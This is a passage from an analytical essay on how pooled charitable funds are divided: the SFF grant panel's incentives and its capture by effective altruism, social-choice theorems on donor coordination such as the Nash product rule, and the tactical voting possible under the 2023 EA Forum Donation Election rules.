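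Knowing the right people also helped. Insiders heard about the fund and learned what it rewarded. A recommender who knew an applicant, or knew someone who did, could judge the applicant's competence in moments, while checking a stranger's would have taken hours. The panel was also more comfortable with people it expected to know the unwritten rules. The best position was close to the panel, but not so close as to create a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from evaluating Lightcone because of his friendships there and his writing for LessWrong, and believes this cost it a decent amount of money. Habryka was conflicted as well, so at most four of the six panel members could fund it. Lightcone still received $880,000.

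The incentive to avoid visible harms came from the judges' meetings. The algorithm gives no weight to a colleague's dislike, but judges wanted to cooperate and sometimes gave way to objections. A cheap project that would probably achieve little could pass because it was unlikely to hurt anyone, while one with a large possible benefit and an obvious danger needed a supporter who was prepared to disappoint colleagues. Vague doubts about competence or unpleasant associations could also greatly reduce an applicant's chances. This weakens the case for the S-Process as a way to back unusual ideas, because even though an enthusiastic judge formally needed nobody's permission, it helped an applicant if nobody complained loudly.

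The case of ALLFED shows how such a doubt could spread. Some of the panel had heard that it was careless with numbers, and they settled on the complaint that it had averaged a range of estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war without lowering the result to reflect the years that passed without one. Mowshowitz made his own estimate, found the project well worth funding anyway, and imposed only a moderate penalty. ALLFED got a large grant, though he thinks the complaint made it smaller.

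ALLFED first replied in the comments that this was not a mistake. The analysis it relied on had already accounted for the absence of nuclear war, so correcting for it again would count the same evidence twice. After several hours on the phone with Mowshowitz, ALLFED's founder, David Denkenberger, lowered the estimate, and Mowshowitz said he was satisfied that Denkenberger was acting in good faith. ALLFED thus accepted much of the criticism but maintained that its overall conclusion still held. The hours of discussion settled one number in one application, and took place after the panel had allocated the money.

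The AI Objectives Institute got its grant although Mowshowitz openly objected. He thought it wanted to use AI to impose a political programme, and it was the only funded organisation he considered actively harmful. He would have vetoed endorsing it if the panel had not given up vetoes. One of the institute's founders answered that the group was trying hard to avoid such an agenda, but conceded that its first publications had probably overemphasised what markets fail to reward and said too little about how government intervention goes wrong. Mowshowitz replied that if there was no such agenda, the publications were highly misleading.

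### What tempted the judges

Tallinn could send less money through recommenders who pushed too hard for their own favourites, or not invite them back. This discouraged manipulation, and presumably also discouraged recommenders from straying far from what Tallinn and their colleagues would find reasonable.

Judges could distort the allocation without scheming, by understating the differences between organisations. Mowshowitz believed that honest estimates of the good a dollar would do should differ between organisations by factors of ten or more. Nobody entered such numbers, and the judges' figures amounted to little more than a ranking. Suppose a judge has $200,000 to divide between two projects that nobody else funds, each with room for $200,000, and believes the first dollar is worth 100 to one and 10 to the other. If the judge enters those figures, the better project gets about $182,000.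 If the judge enters 12 and 10 to avoid seeming extreme, it gets about $109,000, and by the judge's true estimates the total good done falls by 14 per cent.

In the meetings, judges could steer the discussion or choose which facts to stress. Near the end, when they could see the likely grants, they could also free-ride. Mowshowitz adds that he was especially tempted to act strategically when another judge was about to fund something he thought harmful. He could have stopped supporting the projects they both liked, so that the other judge would spend more on those and have less left for the one he thought harmful.

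He says that he resisted such moves and feels strongly that the others did too. His account is good evidence about his own conduct and the panel's mood, but weaker evidence about the other five judges, because a judge who hides an interest in a project looks the same as one who has none.

Mowshowitz suggested first funding any project that most recommenders would fund if they controlled the whole budget. The cost would no longer fall on whichever judge liked the project best, so judges would gain less by hiding their interest. But they would then have a reason to feign support for each other's favourites, so that those projects were funded and everyone shared the cost. He admitted that every mathematical way he could think of to handle a lone enthusiast created terrible strategic incentives. He also wanted judges to be able to enter negative values that the others could see, and to have assistants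 investigate every applicant beforehand. A commenter who had long hoped that volunteer grantmakers would hire such assistants agreed that the idea was worth trying.

### The charge of capture

Mowshowitz's most serious charge was that effective altruism had largely captured the round. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. SFF has no formal tie to it, and Mowshowitz says Tallinn does not consider himself part of it. Yet most of the money went to organisations that explicitly branded themselves as effective altruist in their application titles, and reputations and friendships within the movement strongly influenced the panel. Only one other recommender shared many of these concerns.

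He gives no percentage for that majority, and he counts Lightcone towards it. Lightcone received about 9 per cent of the money, so if the branded share was below 59 per cent, it is not a majority without Lightcone. The titles are also an imperfect guide, because many of them included both the project's name and the name of the organisation that would legally receive the grant. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing extreme suffering in the future, was therefore listed with the Effective Altruism Foundation's name. Such a host suggests a connection, but it is weak evidence of why a judge liked the project.

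A larger gap is the lack of any comparison with the applicants who got nothing. If most of the credible applications came from the movement, even an impartial panel would have given it most of the money. Outsiders may not have applied because they hadn't heard of the fund. That would still be a fault in the round, but a different formula for dividing the money couldn't fix it. The panel also rejected two applicants who wanted to persuade company founders and rich heirs to give. Mowshowitz thought those plans were deeply wrong, and was unhappy that the others' reason for rejecting them was that the expected return was too low.

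Mowshowitz is openly critical of effective altruism, which is a reason to treat his choice of words with caution but also gives more weight to his unreserved praise for how seriously the other recommenders took the work. In the comments, one reader objected that "deeply wrong" and "horrifying" were hard to reconcile with his view that the movement was unusually good compared with the alternatives. He replied that something can be excellent and still have a grave fault. A student who ran a college effective altruism group asked what his central disagreements were. Mowshowitz declined to set them out, partly because of length and partly because he wanted readers to reach their own conclusions. Another commenter, who had made grants for several years, called the account one of the best things a prospective grantmaker in the movement could read.

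A vote or an average of the judges' scores might not have chosen better projects, because the same six judges would have had the same acquaintances and hurried impressions under any rule. Averaging might have favoured insiders more, since five judges who had never heard of an applicant could have outweighed the one who had. SFF could test part of this by running the stored curves through another rule, much as it did in 2024 with its simulated average recommender. That would produce a second list of grants, but someone would still have to find out which grants would do more good.

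## 2019–2023: What theory proves about pooling donations

Mowshowitz admitted that every formula he could think of for handling a lone enthusiast gave judges bad incentives. Economists studying a similar problem have proved that part of this difficulty is unavoidable. In their version, donors contribute money and report their preferences, and a rule divides the total among the projects.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, called on academics to find ways to combine its staff members' views and to coordinate giving across foundations. In 2019 Dominik Peters, who studies voting rules, brought the idea of donor coordination to effective altruists. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020), which Peters co-wrote, recommends one rule and proves what it can guarantee donors.

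In the simplest model, donors only mark which projects they approve of. Each donor values an outcome by the total number of dollars that go to projects they approve of, regardless of who gave the money or how it is divided among those projects.

Suppose two donors have $100 each. One approves of projects A and C, and the other approves of B and C. If they act alone, the first may fund A and the second B, and each sees $100 go to projects they approve of. Knowing each other's preferences would be enough for both to fund C instead, and each would then see $200 go to a project they approve of. Neither gives anything up, because the first donor likes C as much as A and the second likes it as much as B.

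A division is *efficient* if no other division of the same money would give one donor more without giving another less. Funding A and B is not efficient. A rule gives donors an *incentive to take part* if every extra dollar a donor contributes adds at least a dollar to the projects that donor approves. It gives everyone a *fair share* if the donors could have produced the same division by each giving their contribution only to projects they approve. For any group of donors, the projects that at least one member approves then receive at least as much as the group contributed.

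Simple rules tend to fail one of these. If the two donors each split their money evenly among the projects they approve, both get a fair share, but A and B receive $50 each, so each donor sees only $150 go to projects they approve. Giving everything to the project with the most support is efficient, but donors who don't approve that project get nothing and would do better to withdraw.

### The Nash product rule

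Brandl and colleagues recommend the *Nash product rule*, which comes from the same bargaining solution that set Alice's and Bob's shares of project X. If donor *i* contributes *C*ᵢ and the amount reaching projects they approve is *u*ᵢ, the rule chooses the division that maximises

(*u*₁)^*C*₁ × (*u*₂)^*C*₂ × … × (*u*ₙ)^*C*ₙ

For the two donors above, that means maximising (*a* + *c*)^100 × (*b* + *c*)^100, where *a*, *b* and *c* are the amounts for the three projects and add up to $200. Moving a dollar from A to C leaves the first donor's total (*a* + *c*) unchanged and raises the second donor's (*b* + *c*) by a dollar. Moving a dollar from B to C raises the first donor's total and leaves the second's unchanged, so C gets all $200.

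The exponents make larger gifts count for more. If one donor with $300 approves only A and another with $100 approves only B, A gets $300 and B gets $100. Without the exponents, each project would get $200, and half of B's money would come from the donor who approves only A.

Maximising the product of the donors' totals, instead of their sum, protects people with unusual tastes, because a zero for any one donor would make the whole product zero. The rule gives the same result as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the totals, each weighted by that donor's contribution. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong showed in 2002 that the logarithm is the only function that, when summed this way, always gives like-minded donors their fair share.

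Each donor's money goes to the projects they approve in proportion to those projects' totals, so donors can work out their own payments from the published totals. The same rule can be used to find the totals. Every project starts with some money, each donor splits their contribution in proportion to the latest totals of the projects they approve, and donors then repeat the split with the new totals. In the example, if the three projects start with equal amounts, C's total rises from $67 to $100, $133, $160 and $178, approaching $200.

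*Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandt, Brandl and colleagues, 2021) compares three rules on a case with more disagreement. "Dichotomous" means that each donor answers yes or no to each project. Five donors give $100 each. Donor 1 approves projects P and R, donor 2 approves P and S, donor 3 approves Q and R, donor 4 approves Q and S, and donor 5 approves only P. The last five columns show, for each donor, how much money goes to projects that donor approves.

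| Rule | P / Q / R / S | Donor 1 | Donor 2 | Donor 3 | Donor 4 | Donor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most popular project takes everything | $500 / 0 / 0 / 0 | $500 | $500 | $0 | $0 | $500 |
| Each donor funds the most popular project on their own list, splitting ties | $300 / 100 / 50 / 50 | $350 | $350 | $150 | $150 | $300 |
| Nash product rule | $300 / 200 / 0 / 0 | $300 | $300 | $200 | $200 | $300 |

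If the most popular project gets all the money, donors 3 and 4 pay for something they don't want. Letting each donor fund the most popular project on their own list avoids this but is slightly inefficient. Moving R's $50 to P and S's $50 to Q would put another $50 into projects donor 5 supports and leave no other donor worse off. Under the Nash product rule, donors 1, 2 and 5 pay for P, donors 3 and 4 pay for Q, and no such improvement is possible.

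### Why joining pays

The main theorem in *Funding Public Projects* is that the Nash product rule gives donors an incentive to take part. A donor who sends a dollar directly to an approved project gets a dollar of value from it. Under the rule, the donor gets at least that much, and often more, because other people's money also shifts toward projects the donor approves of.

In other words, a new contribution never increases the amount going to projects its donor rejects. Suppose other donors have given $400, of which $100 goes to projects a newcomer doesn't approve of. If the newcomer adds $100, those projects still get at most $100 in total, so the projects the newcomer approves of get at least $400, up from $300.

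The proof increases the newcomer's contribution in tiny steps. Let *T* be the pool and *r* the fraction of it going to projects the newcomer rejects. If a tiny addition *d* went entirely to projects the newcomer approves and nothing else moved, *r* would fall by *rd*/*T*. Brandl and colleagues show that *r* falls at least that fast under the rule. They compare the rule's new choice with a simpler adjustment that raises all the newcomer's approved projects by one percentage and cuts all the others by another. The rule picks the highest product available, so the product under its choice must be at least as high as under the simpler adjustment. Only the newcomer's exponent has grown, so the improvement has to come from a larger total for the newcomer's approved projects. Adding up the tiny steps gives the guarantee for a contribution of any size.

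The guarantee is weaker when donors can say how much they like each project. Suppose two donors have $100 each. One values only D, while the other values a dollar to D at 1 and a dollar to E at 3. The Nash product rule gives D $150 and E $50, which is worth 300 to the second donor. If that donor had given their $100 directly to E instead, D and E would each have received $100, which is worth 400 to them. The guarantee holds only in the sense that all the second donor's money goes to projects they see some value in, even though half of it goes to D, which they like less.

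Brandl and colleagues prove that with at least three donors and four projects, no efficient rule can guarantee every donor as much extra value as they would get by sending their money to their favourite project. They accept the weaker guarantee partly because they are also considering taxpayers and neighbours who have poor alternatives to taking part. In Italy, for example, taxpayers can direct 0.5 per cent of their income tax to an organisation of their choice, and otherwise the government keeps it. Donors to AI safety have a better alternative, because they can give directly to E.

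### What a false ballot can gain

A donor can also join the pool and misreport which projects they approve. Suppose donor 1 in the table hides their approval of P and ticks only R. The Nash product rule then stops counting P's money as a benefit to donor 1 and funds R to compensate. P and R get $167 each, and Q and S get $83 each. Donor 1 still likes P, so $333 now goes to projects they approve, up from $300. For donor 5, who approves only P, that amount falls from $300 to $167.

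This is free-riding with a ballot, the same move that recommender 1 made by hiding an interest in X.

*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) examines how much voters can gain from such lies. In its model, voters with equal weight divide a common budget. Under the Nash product rule, lying can at most double what a voter would get by voting honestly. The rule also guarantees a strong form of fair share. If 40 per cent of the voters all approve a particular project, then the portion of the budget that goes to projects a voter approves, averaged across that group, is at least 40 per cent. Aziz and colleagues prove that no rule with this guarantee can limit the gain from lying to less than a factor of two.

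Other rules can reward lying much more. One repeatedly finds the most popular project, gives it the shares of everyone who approves it, and removes those voters from the count. It is much easier to explain, and on the table's ballots it gives the same $300 to P and $200 to Q. But when two projects are nearly tied, one voter can redirect many other people's shares by changing which project comes first, so the largest possible gain from lying grows in proportion to the number of voters.

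Aziz and colleagues simulated votes under the Nash product rule and found that in almost every case some voter could gain by lying, though never by much. Whether such small gains are harmless depends on how easily donors can find them. A voter facing hundreds of secret ballots would probably not bother to look, but six judges who have met four times and can rerun the calculation might.

### Why no rule avoids the problem

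No rule in the table is efficient, fair and strategyproof. Giving everything to the most popular project is efficient and strategyproof but unfair, because it leaves some donors with nothing. Sending each donor's money to the most popular project on their own list is fair and strategyproof but not efficient. The Nash product rule is efficient and fair but not strategyproof.

Brandl, Brandt, Peters and Christian Stricker proved that with at least four projects and six donors who approve or reject each project, no rule is efficient, strategyproof and certain to fund at least one project that each donor approves. Any amount above zero satisfies this last condition, even if it is far less than a fair share. The result holds even if the rule only has to prevent lies that move the entire pool to projects the liar approves. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong had conjectured in 2005 that no rule has all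 three properties.

*Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2023), a later talk on the same work, gives a short proof for five donors. The proof assumes that the rule treats all donors alike and all projects alike. It fits the ballots already in the table if we now suppose that donor 4 really approves P and Q and lied by ticking Q and S.

If donor 4 is honest, the five donors approve, in order, P and R; P and S; Q and R; P and Q; and P alone. Swapping the names of Q and R gives the same set of ballots in a different order, so an impartial rule has to give Q and R the same amount. That amount can't be zero, because the rule must fund at least one project each donor approves, and donor 3 approves only Q and R. Some of the pool therefore goes to R, which donor 4 doesn't approve.

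If donor 4 lies, R and S are the interchangeable pair and must get equal amounts. But giving them any money would be inefficient, because moving a dollar from R to P and another from S to Q would put an extra dollar into projects donor 5 approves and leave donors 1 to 4 exactly as well off, going by their ballots. An efficient rule therefore gives the whole $500 to P and Q. Donor 4 really approves both, so by lying, donor 4 gets all the money spent on projects they approve.

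The conflict arises because an efficient rule must drop projects that others can replace, and a donor's ballot affects which projects those are. Under the Nash product rule, this lie gets $500 to projects that donor 4 really approves of, instead of about $435.

Without the assumption of impartiality, the proof needs six donors and goes through 386 sets of ballots. Brandl and colleagues used a computer to find it. Searching over dollar amounts would have been infeasible, but they could ignore the amounts because the efficiency of a division and the success of a lie aimed at capturing the whole pool both depend only on which projects get any money at all. This reduced the search to a huge yes-or-no problem of a kind that existing software solves well.

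A group of donors therefore has to choose what to give up. If its members would happily fund anything on a shortlist, the rule in the table's middle row may be the best choice. It gives them no reason to lie, keeps the fair share and the incentive to take part, and puts all $200 into C in the opening example. In the five-donor case, it wasted a possible $50 for one donor. The waste can be severe in other cases, but donors can at least see where their own money went.

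### Donors who want balance

Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2023), in *Coordinating Charitable Donations*, escape the impossibility by changing what donors want. Their donors care about balance. Each one sets a target weight for every project they support and judges a division by whichever of those projects has the least money relative to its weight:

*u*ᵢ = the smallest value of (money for the project ÷ donor *i*'s weight for it)

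Economists call these *Leontief preferences*. A donor with a weight of 2 for one project and 1 for another wants the first to have twice as much money. If one project already has more than this ratio requires, giving more money to that project alone is worth nothing to the donor.

Suppose one donor has $900 and supports projects A, B and C equally, while another has $100 and supports C and D equally. If each donor splits their money evenly, A and B get $300 each, C gets $350 and D gets only $50. The second donor would prefer to give the whole $100 to D, since the first donor already gives C $300. The mechanism recommends this, so A, B and C get $300 each and D gets $100.

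In general, the mechanism finds a set of payments that no donor would want to change on their own, given what the others pay. Brandt and colleagues prove that there is always exactly one division of the total with this property, and that it is efficient and maximises the Nash product for these preferences. Donors can reach it without a central organiser by repeatedly adjusting their payments in response to each other, if they can see where the money has gone.

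The mechanism is *group-strategyproof*, meaning that no group of donors can misstate their preferences or hold back money in a way that makes one of them better off and none of them worse off. If a group succeeded, the projects its members were most worried about would all have at least as much money as before, and some would have more. The group hasn't given more, so the extra money must come from an outsider. Outsiders only fund projects that are furthest behind by their own standards, so if such a project has at least as much money as before, the outsider is no worse off either. We could therefore add the outsider to the group and repeat the argument until no outsiders are left to provide the extra money, which is impossible because the total hasn't grown.

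The escape depends heavily on the donors' preferences. In the opening example, one donor supports A and C and the other supports B and C. If each donor cares only about the total dollars going to projects they support, C gets all $200. If they have Leontief preferences with equal weights, each project gets about $67.

In a middle case, donors like balance but will accept less of it in return for more money overall. Brandt and colleagues test their mechanism on two such donors, who have $6 each. The first supports projects A and C, the second supports B and C, and each measures value by multiplying the amounts their two projects get. The mechanism gives each project $4, which is worth 16 to each donor. Giving $3 to A, $3 to B and $6 to C would be worth 18 to both, so the mechanism is no longer efficient. It is also no longer strategyproof, because if the first donor claims to support only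 A, then A gets $6 and the others get $3 each, which raises that donor's value to 18.

### How well the assumptions fit AI safety

Leontief preferences fit a donor who wants to fund technical research and policy work in fixed proportions better than a donor who wants the best use of the next dollar. SFF's curves assume the second kind of donor, because they let a large gain in one project offset a loss in another. A Leontief donor would consider a division worthless if any project on their list got nothing, however much the others got. If a project withdrew, the organisers would therefore have to remove it from every ballot for the mechanism to make sense. The guarantee of honesty thus probably applies to few AI safety donors.

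Yes-or-no approval fails in a different way, because donors can't use it to express the tenfold differences that Mowshowitz expected between organisations. Suppose each donor in the opening example values a dollar to their own favourite, A or B, at 10 and a dollar to C at 1. If they approve every project they see some value in, the Nash product rule puts all $200 into C, which is worth 200 to each of them. Each would have got 1,000 by giving their $100 to their favourite. Pooling helps these two only if a dollar to C is worth more than half as much to them as a dollar to their favourite. With six such donors, the threshold falls to a sixth. Approval therefore works well for donors who have already agreed on a shortlist but badly for a panel of strong enthusiasts.

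*Funding Public Projects* also assumes that a project's millionth dollar is worth as much as its first. The Nash product rule can be used with falling curves like SFF's, but the theorem about contributions doesn't cover them. In the earlier example with two recommenders, the S-Process gave X $60,000, Y $90,000 and Z $50,000. That was inefficient, because moving $10,000 from each of Y and Z to X would have raised recommender 1's value from 978 to 992 and recommender 2's from 670 to 688. The Nash product rule would instead give X about $77,600, Y $71,500 and Z $50,900, raising recommender 2's value to 728 but lowering recommender 1's to 945.

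The Nash product rule gives the shared project more than the S-Process does when everybody is honest, but Recommender 1 would also gain more by hiding an interest in X. The lie would raise their value to 1,006, or 6.5 per cent above the honest result, compared with 3 per cent under the S-Process. X would lose about $20,000 instead of $2,900. The limit that Aziz and colleagues proved does apply to falling curves, but it only caps the liar's value at double the honest result, far above the gain in this example.

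Applicants might also find the rule hard to accept. *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent* (2024) points out that even experts can struggle to check a result by hand and that a project can lose money when another voter approves it. In the smallest example Brandl and colleagues found, which has nine voters and four projects, the project's share falls from 66.6 to 65.8 per cent. They have found no large drops, so this is unlikely to matter much in dollars, but an organiser would still have to explain to a charity why gaining a supporter reduced its funding.

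A more serious gap for AI safety is that donors in these models can't rate a project as harmful. The lowest value they can give it is zero, as with SFF's curves. Guaranteeing a fair share would make a harmful grant harder to stop, because the project's supporters are assured that their money will go to something they approve of, even if every other donor thinks it is dangerous.

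## 2023: A points vote with elimination and transfer

The first Donation Election on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, used none of the rules that economists had been studying. Its organisers wrote their own rules in November 2023, partly from suggestions by Forum users. One user asked why real elections always seem to use methods invented by non-experts, while well-studied ones stay in academic papers.

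In December, 341 people voted on how to divide $34,856 among 24 candidates, most of which were unrelated to AI. Rethink Priorities, a research group that works on several causes, got $12,848 (36.9 per cent). Charity Entrepreneurship's fund for the new charities it helps start got $11,351 (32.6 per cent), and the Animal Welfare Fund got $10,657 (30.6 per cent). The two AI safety candidates, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), got nothing, although the Long-Term Future Fund had the second-highest total when counting began.

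### The fund and the ballot

Anyone could give to the fund, and the Forum's online team at the Centre for Effective Altruism matched donations up to $5,000. In *Participate in the Donation Election and the first weekly theme*, Lizka (2023) explained on the team's behalf that donors got no extra votes and voters didn't have to donate. Voters were therefore dividing a common budget rather than their own money.

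Under the organisers' first plan, *EA Forum* (2023), only people who had an account by 22 October could vote. The organisers wanted to prevent manipulation and accepted that the rule would also exclude genuine newcomers. The 341 voters were about 8 per cent of the people active on the Forum in November. Before voting opened, users could cast anonymous "pre-votes", which didn't count but showed everyone which candidates were likely to be popular. This helped the discussion, but tactical voters could also use the pre-votes as a rough opinion poll.

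Users could propose any candidate on a list kept by Giving What We Can if they raised at least $50 for it. *Meet the candidates in the Forum's Donation Election (2023)* (Lizka, 2023) lists six groups that work across causes, seven for animals, six for catastrophic risks and the far future, and five for global health. In the catastrophic-risk group, MIRI wanted money for technical research and public outreach, and the Long-Term Future Fund would have passed the money on as grants. The other four included a biosecurity programme and ALLFED, the charity whose estimate of nuclear risk had troubled the SFF panel.

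Two AI safety training and research programmes, MATS and PIBBSS, were looking for money at the time but weren't on the ballot. MATS needed $21,000 for each additional trainee, and PIBBSS needed $35,000 to support one more researcher for six months. The whole fund would have paid for one MATS trainee, with some money left over, or almost all the cost of one PIBBSS researcher.

Voters chose the candidates they had opinions about and gave each one any number of points. The software scaled every ballot to the same total, so only the ratios between a voter's points mattered. Voters could change their points until 15 December and add a note explaining their choices. The organisers preferred points to rankings because they wanted to know how strongly people felt and hoped choosing numbers would make voters think harder about the differences between charities.

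### How points became money

The count worked like this:

1. Scale each ballot to 100 points and add up the points for each candidate.
2. Remove the candidate with the lowest total.
3. Move each ballot's points for that candidate to the same voter's other remaining candidates, keeping the ratios between them unchanged.
4. Repeat until three candidates are left, and divide the money among them in proportion to their points.

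Suppose a voter gives 60 points to one candidate, 30 to a second and 10 to a third. If the first candidate is eliminated, the other two share its 60 points in proportion to the points they already have from this voter, which brings them to 75 and 25. If the second is eliminated as well, the third gets all 100. Candidates tied for last place would be eliminated together, unless that left fewer than three. In that case, first-round totals would break the tie, and chance would break any tie that remained.

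A ballot is exhausted when every candidate the voter supported has been eliminated. Exhausted ballots normally stop counting, but here the software split each one's 100 points equally among the remaining candidates. The organisers reasoned that if many people had backed only unpopular candidates, the finalists would be projects those voters either considered less effective or hadn't thought much about, so it seemed sensible to treat the finalists a little more equally.

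An exhausted ballot adds the same number of points to every remaining candidate. This could not change which candidates won, because the one in last place stays there, but it brings the final shares closer together. In 2023, 27 per cent of voters gave no points to any of the three winners. If their ballots had stopped counting, Rethink Priorities would have received about $450 more, most of it from the Animal Welfare Fund's share.

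### Why a token point is nearly free

Suppose, for simplicity, that 100 voters have 100 points each and only two candidates will share the money. Forty voters give A 60 points and D 40, 35 give B 60 and D 40, and 25 give C 60 and D 40.

| Stage | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First count | 2,400 | 2,100 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| After C goes out | 2,400 | 2,100 | – | 5,500 |
| After B goes out | 2,400 | – | – | 7,600 |

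C's voters have only D left on their ballots, so all their points move to D. The same happens to B's voters, and D ends with 76 per cent of the money and A with 24 per cent.

If A's 40 voters instead each give A 99 points and D only 1, A starts with 3,960 points and D with 2,440. C and B are still eliminated in that order, and their points still go to D, which ends with 6,040. A's share rises from 24 to 39.6 per cent, although nobody's opinion of any project has changed.

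The single point for D on those ballots protected A's voters in case A was eliminated. If that had happened, D would have been the only candidate left on each ballot, and its 1 point would have become 100. A's voters would have had the same influence from then on as if they had given D 40 points at the start. Giving D the point lowered A's share only slightly, from the 40 per cent it would have had with all 100 points.

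A voter who gives D no points has no such insurance. Suppose one of C's 25 voters gives all 100 points to C. C is still eliminated first, the ballot is exhausted, and in the final count the software gives 50 of its points to D and 50 to A, which this voter doesn't support. If the voter had given 99 points to C and 1 to D, all 100 would have gone to D, so D would have received 50 more.

A's gain also depends on the other voters staying honest, and B's supporters can use the same tactic. In the table below, "concentrating" means giving 99 points to the favourite and 1 to D. The values assume that the original points show how much a voter values each dollar a project receives, so everyone values D getting all the money at 40.

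| Who concentrates | Final shares | Value to an A voter | Value to a B voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | D 76%, A 24% | 44.8 | 30.4 |
| Only A's voters | D 60.4%, A 39.6% | 47.9 | 24.2 |
| Only B's voters | D 65.35%, B 34.65% | 26.1 | 46.9 |
| Both groups | A 52.5%, B 47.5% | 31.5 | 28.5 |

Each group does better by concentrating its points, whatever the other group does. But if both do it, D is eliminated at the first count with only 1,075 points, even though it is the only project that all 100 voters support. Both groups end up worse off than if they had voted honestly, and all the money goes to projects that C's voters don't support. Two SFF recommenders who both hide their interest in X do the same kind of damage.

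### The objection about supporting two candidates

A Forum user raised the problem before the vote, arguing that a voter who likes both A and B can't support one without harming the other. If the voter splits the points, both might fall short, so the voter should put all the points on either A or B.

Another user answered that this overlooked the transfers. If the voter gives points to both candidates and one is eliminated, the ballot's full weight moves to the other. A voter who wants at least one of them in the top three does about as well splitting the points 99–1 as 50–50, but does worse putting all 100 on one candidate.

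The critic accepted most of this but gave a counterexample. Suppose that before the last ballot arrives, A has 933 points, B has 977, C has 1,000 and D has 1,001, and three candidates will share the money. The last voter wants to help A and B.

| Last voter's points | A | B | C | D | Who goes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to A | 1,033 | 977 | 1,000 | 1,001 | B |
| 60 to A, 40 to B | 993 | 1,017 | 1,000 | 1,001 | A |
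| 70 to A, 30 to B | 1,003 | 1,007 | 1,000 | 1,001 | C |
| 100 to B | 933 | 1,077 | 1,000 | 1,001 | A |

The 60–40 split looks like an honest ballot from someone who prefers A, but the voter's support for B gets A eliminated. Any split that gives A between 67 and 77 points would save both, but nobody could know that without seeing nearly all the other ballots. The critic granted that such a close result was unlikely and didn't consider the flaw critical.

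The transfer rule therefore removes one of the two reasons to concentrate points. Backing an unpopular candidate no longer wastes a ballot, provided the voter also gives points to a candidate who survives longer. But points don't transfer until a candidate is eliminated. Until then, every point given to B is one fewer for A, which can get A eliminated or, if both survive, reduce A's share of the money. The best tactic is still to concentrate points, but to give the voter's lower choices token points rather than zeros.

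The organisers had mainly worried about wasted ballots. In *Vote in the Donation Election by 15 December*, Lizka (2023) told people that their points should roughly show how they would divide the money themselves. She made an exception for charities they wouldn't fund at all, which could still get a few points if the voter had thought about them and preferred some to others. This was close to the token-point advice, although she didn't suggest taking points away from a second choice. After the election she agreed that concentrating points was the best tactic under very reasonable assumptions, but said few voters had done it.

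### The alternatives

The critic proposed approval voting, which the organisers had originally expected to use. Voters could then support both A and B without dividing points between them. This would help only partly if the money were still divided in proportion to votes. Suppose everyone in the four-candidate example approves of their favourite and D. D gets 100 approvals and A gets 40, so A's share is 28.6 per cent. If A's voters stop approving D, A's share rises to 40 per cent. Approving a second candidate can also let it beat the voter's favourite to the last available place.

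Lizka rejected approval voting because people who know that few others share their taste would often have no reason to vote for their favourite, and she wanted their votes to matter too. She thought approval voting might work decently if more than three candidates could win.

The critic also suggested choosing the three winners in one count, perhaps using only the order of the candidates on each ballot, and settling their shares in a second. The 60–40 ballot could then no longer eliminate the voter's favourite. In the four-candidate example, though, D would be eliminated first because nobody ranks it first. A separate vote on shares would also still reward exaggeration. If A and D were the finalists and the rule averaged everyone's proposed split, A's voters could raise A's share from 24 to 40 per cent by claiming to want nothing for D.

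Some users favoured quadratic voting, which encourages voters to spread their support because casting twice as many votes for a candidate takes four times as many credits. Lizka saw little need for this, because the election was meant to combine people's beliefs about charities, not to get them to pay for something they would all use. She also worried about collusion. If two friends have 100 credits each and different favourites, each can cast 10 votes for their own. If they agree to split their credits equally between the two charities, each charity gets about 14 votes.

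Another possibility was to drop the limit of three winners, which Lizka said was the main thing she would probably change. The organisers had announced the limit before they realised how awkward it was, and she feared that donors would feel misled if they changed it after people had given. Without a limit, everyone could see their vote move some money, but the smallest grants might cost more to send than they were worth.

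Dividing all the money in proportion to votes would remove the need to abandon an unpopular favourite, but it would not remove tactical voting entirely, contrary to the claim in *Allocate Donation Election Funds by Proportional Representation*, a later proposal on the Forum. A voter who cares about A and D in the ratio 60 to 40 would still do best by giving A everything. If everyone in the example gave everything to their favourite, A would get 40 per cent, B 35, C 25 and D nothing. Under this system, each Forum voter in 2023 would have directed about $102, and one commenter sarcastically suggested that people could achieve the same result by giving their own money to whatever they thought best.

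Other commenters were more concerned that if voters name only their favourite, the organisers learn almost nothing about their other preferences. The 2023 rule, however, gave voters little reason to study a charity they didn't expect to reach the top three. A threshold of, say, 5 per cent would avoid tiny grants, but voters would again have to guess which charities would clear it. MIRI, with 3 per cent of the points at the first count, would have missed it.

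The organisers considered letting people rank candidates instead of giving them points. Ranking three candidates works much like giving them 1,000,000, 1,000 and 1 points, and some voters would have found it easier. The Forum switched to ranked ballots in 2024. *Donation Election*, the guide for that year's voters, explains that a candidate they leave unranked will never get points from them.

### How people voted

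The published results show little sign of tactical concentration. The median voter gave points to three candidates, and gave their favourite twice as many as their second choice. Among voters who backed at least two candidates, only seven gave their favourite at least 20 times as many points as their second choice. One person openly described the tactic, which was to give almost all the points to a first choice, almost all of the rest to a second, and so on until the ballot included someone sure to reach the top three. This person also argued that nobody should distribute points as if building a diversified portfolio.

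But many voters wanted to fund several causes. Almost three quarters gave points to more than one of the four broad causes, and some explained that they liked to split their giving between saving lives now and preventing catastrophes later. Spreading points isn't a mistake for these voters, because an extra dollar to their favourite is worth less to them once it has some money. The objection rests on the assumption that voters always want as much as possible to go to their favourite, which isn't true of them.

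The stakes were also low. If one of A's supporters in the example switches from 60–40 to 99–1, 39 per cent of that voter's share moves from D to A, which would have been about $40 in the real election. Voters who ignore a $40 advantage might not ignore one of $40,000, so the honest-looking ballots of 2023 are weak evidence about how people would use the rule in a large grant round.

Some voters did think about what others would do. One favoured poverty and animal charities because they expected many others to give points to projects for the long-term future. Another, who cared most about the long term, also gave points to animal charities to have a say between them if all the long-term candidates lost, which is how the transfers were supposed to work. The 27 per cent of voters whose ballots ended up exhausted had given no points to any of the three winners, so they had no say in how the money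 was divided among them.

### Why the AI safety candidates lost

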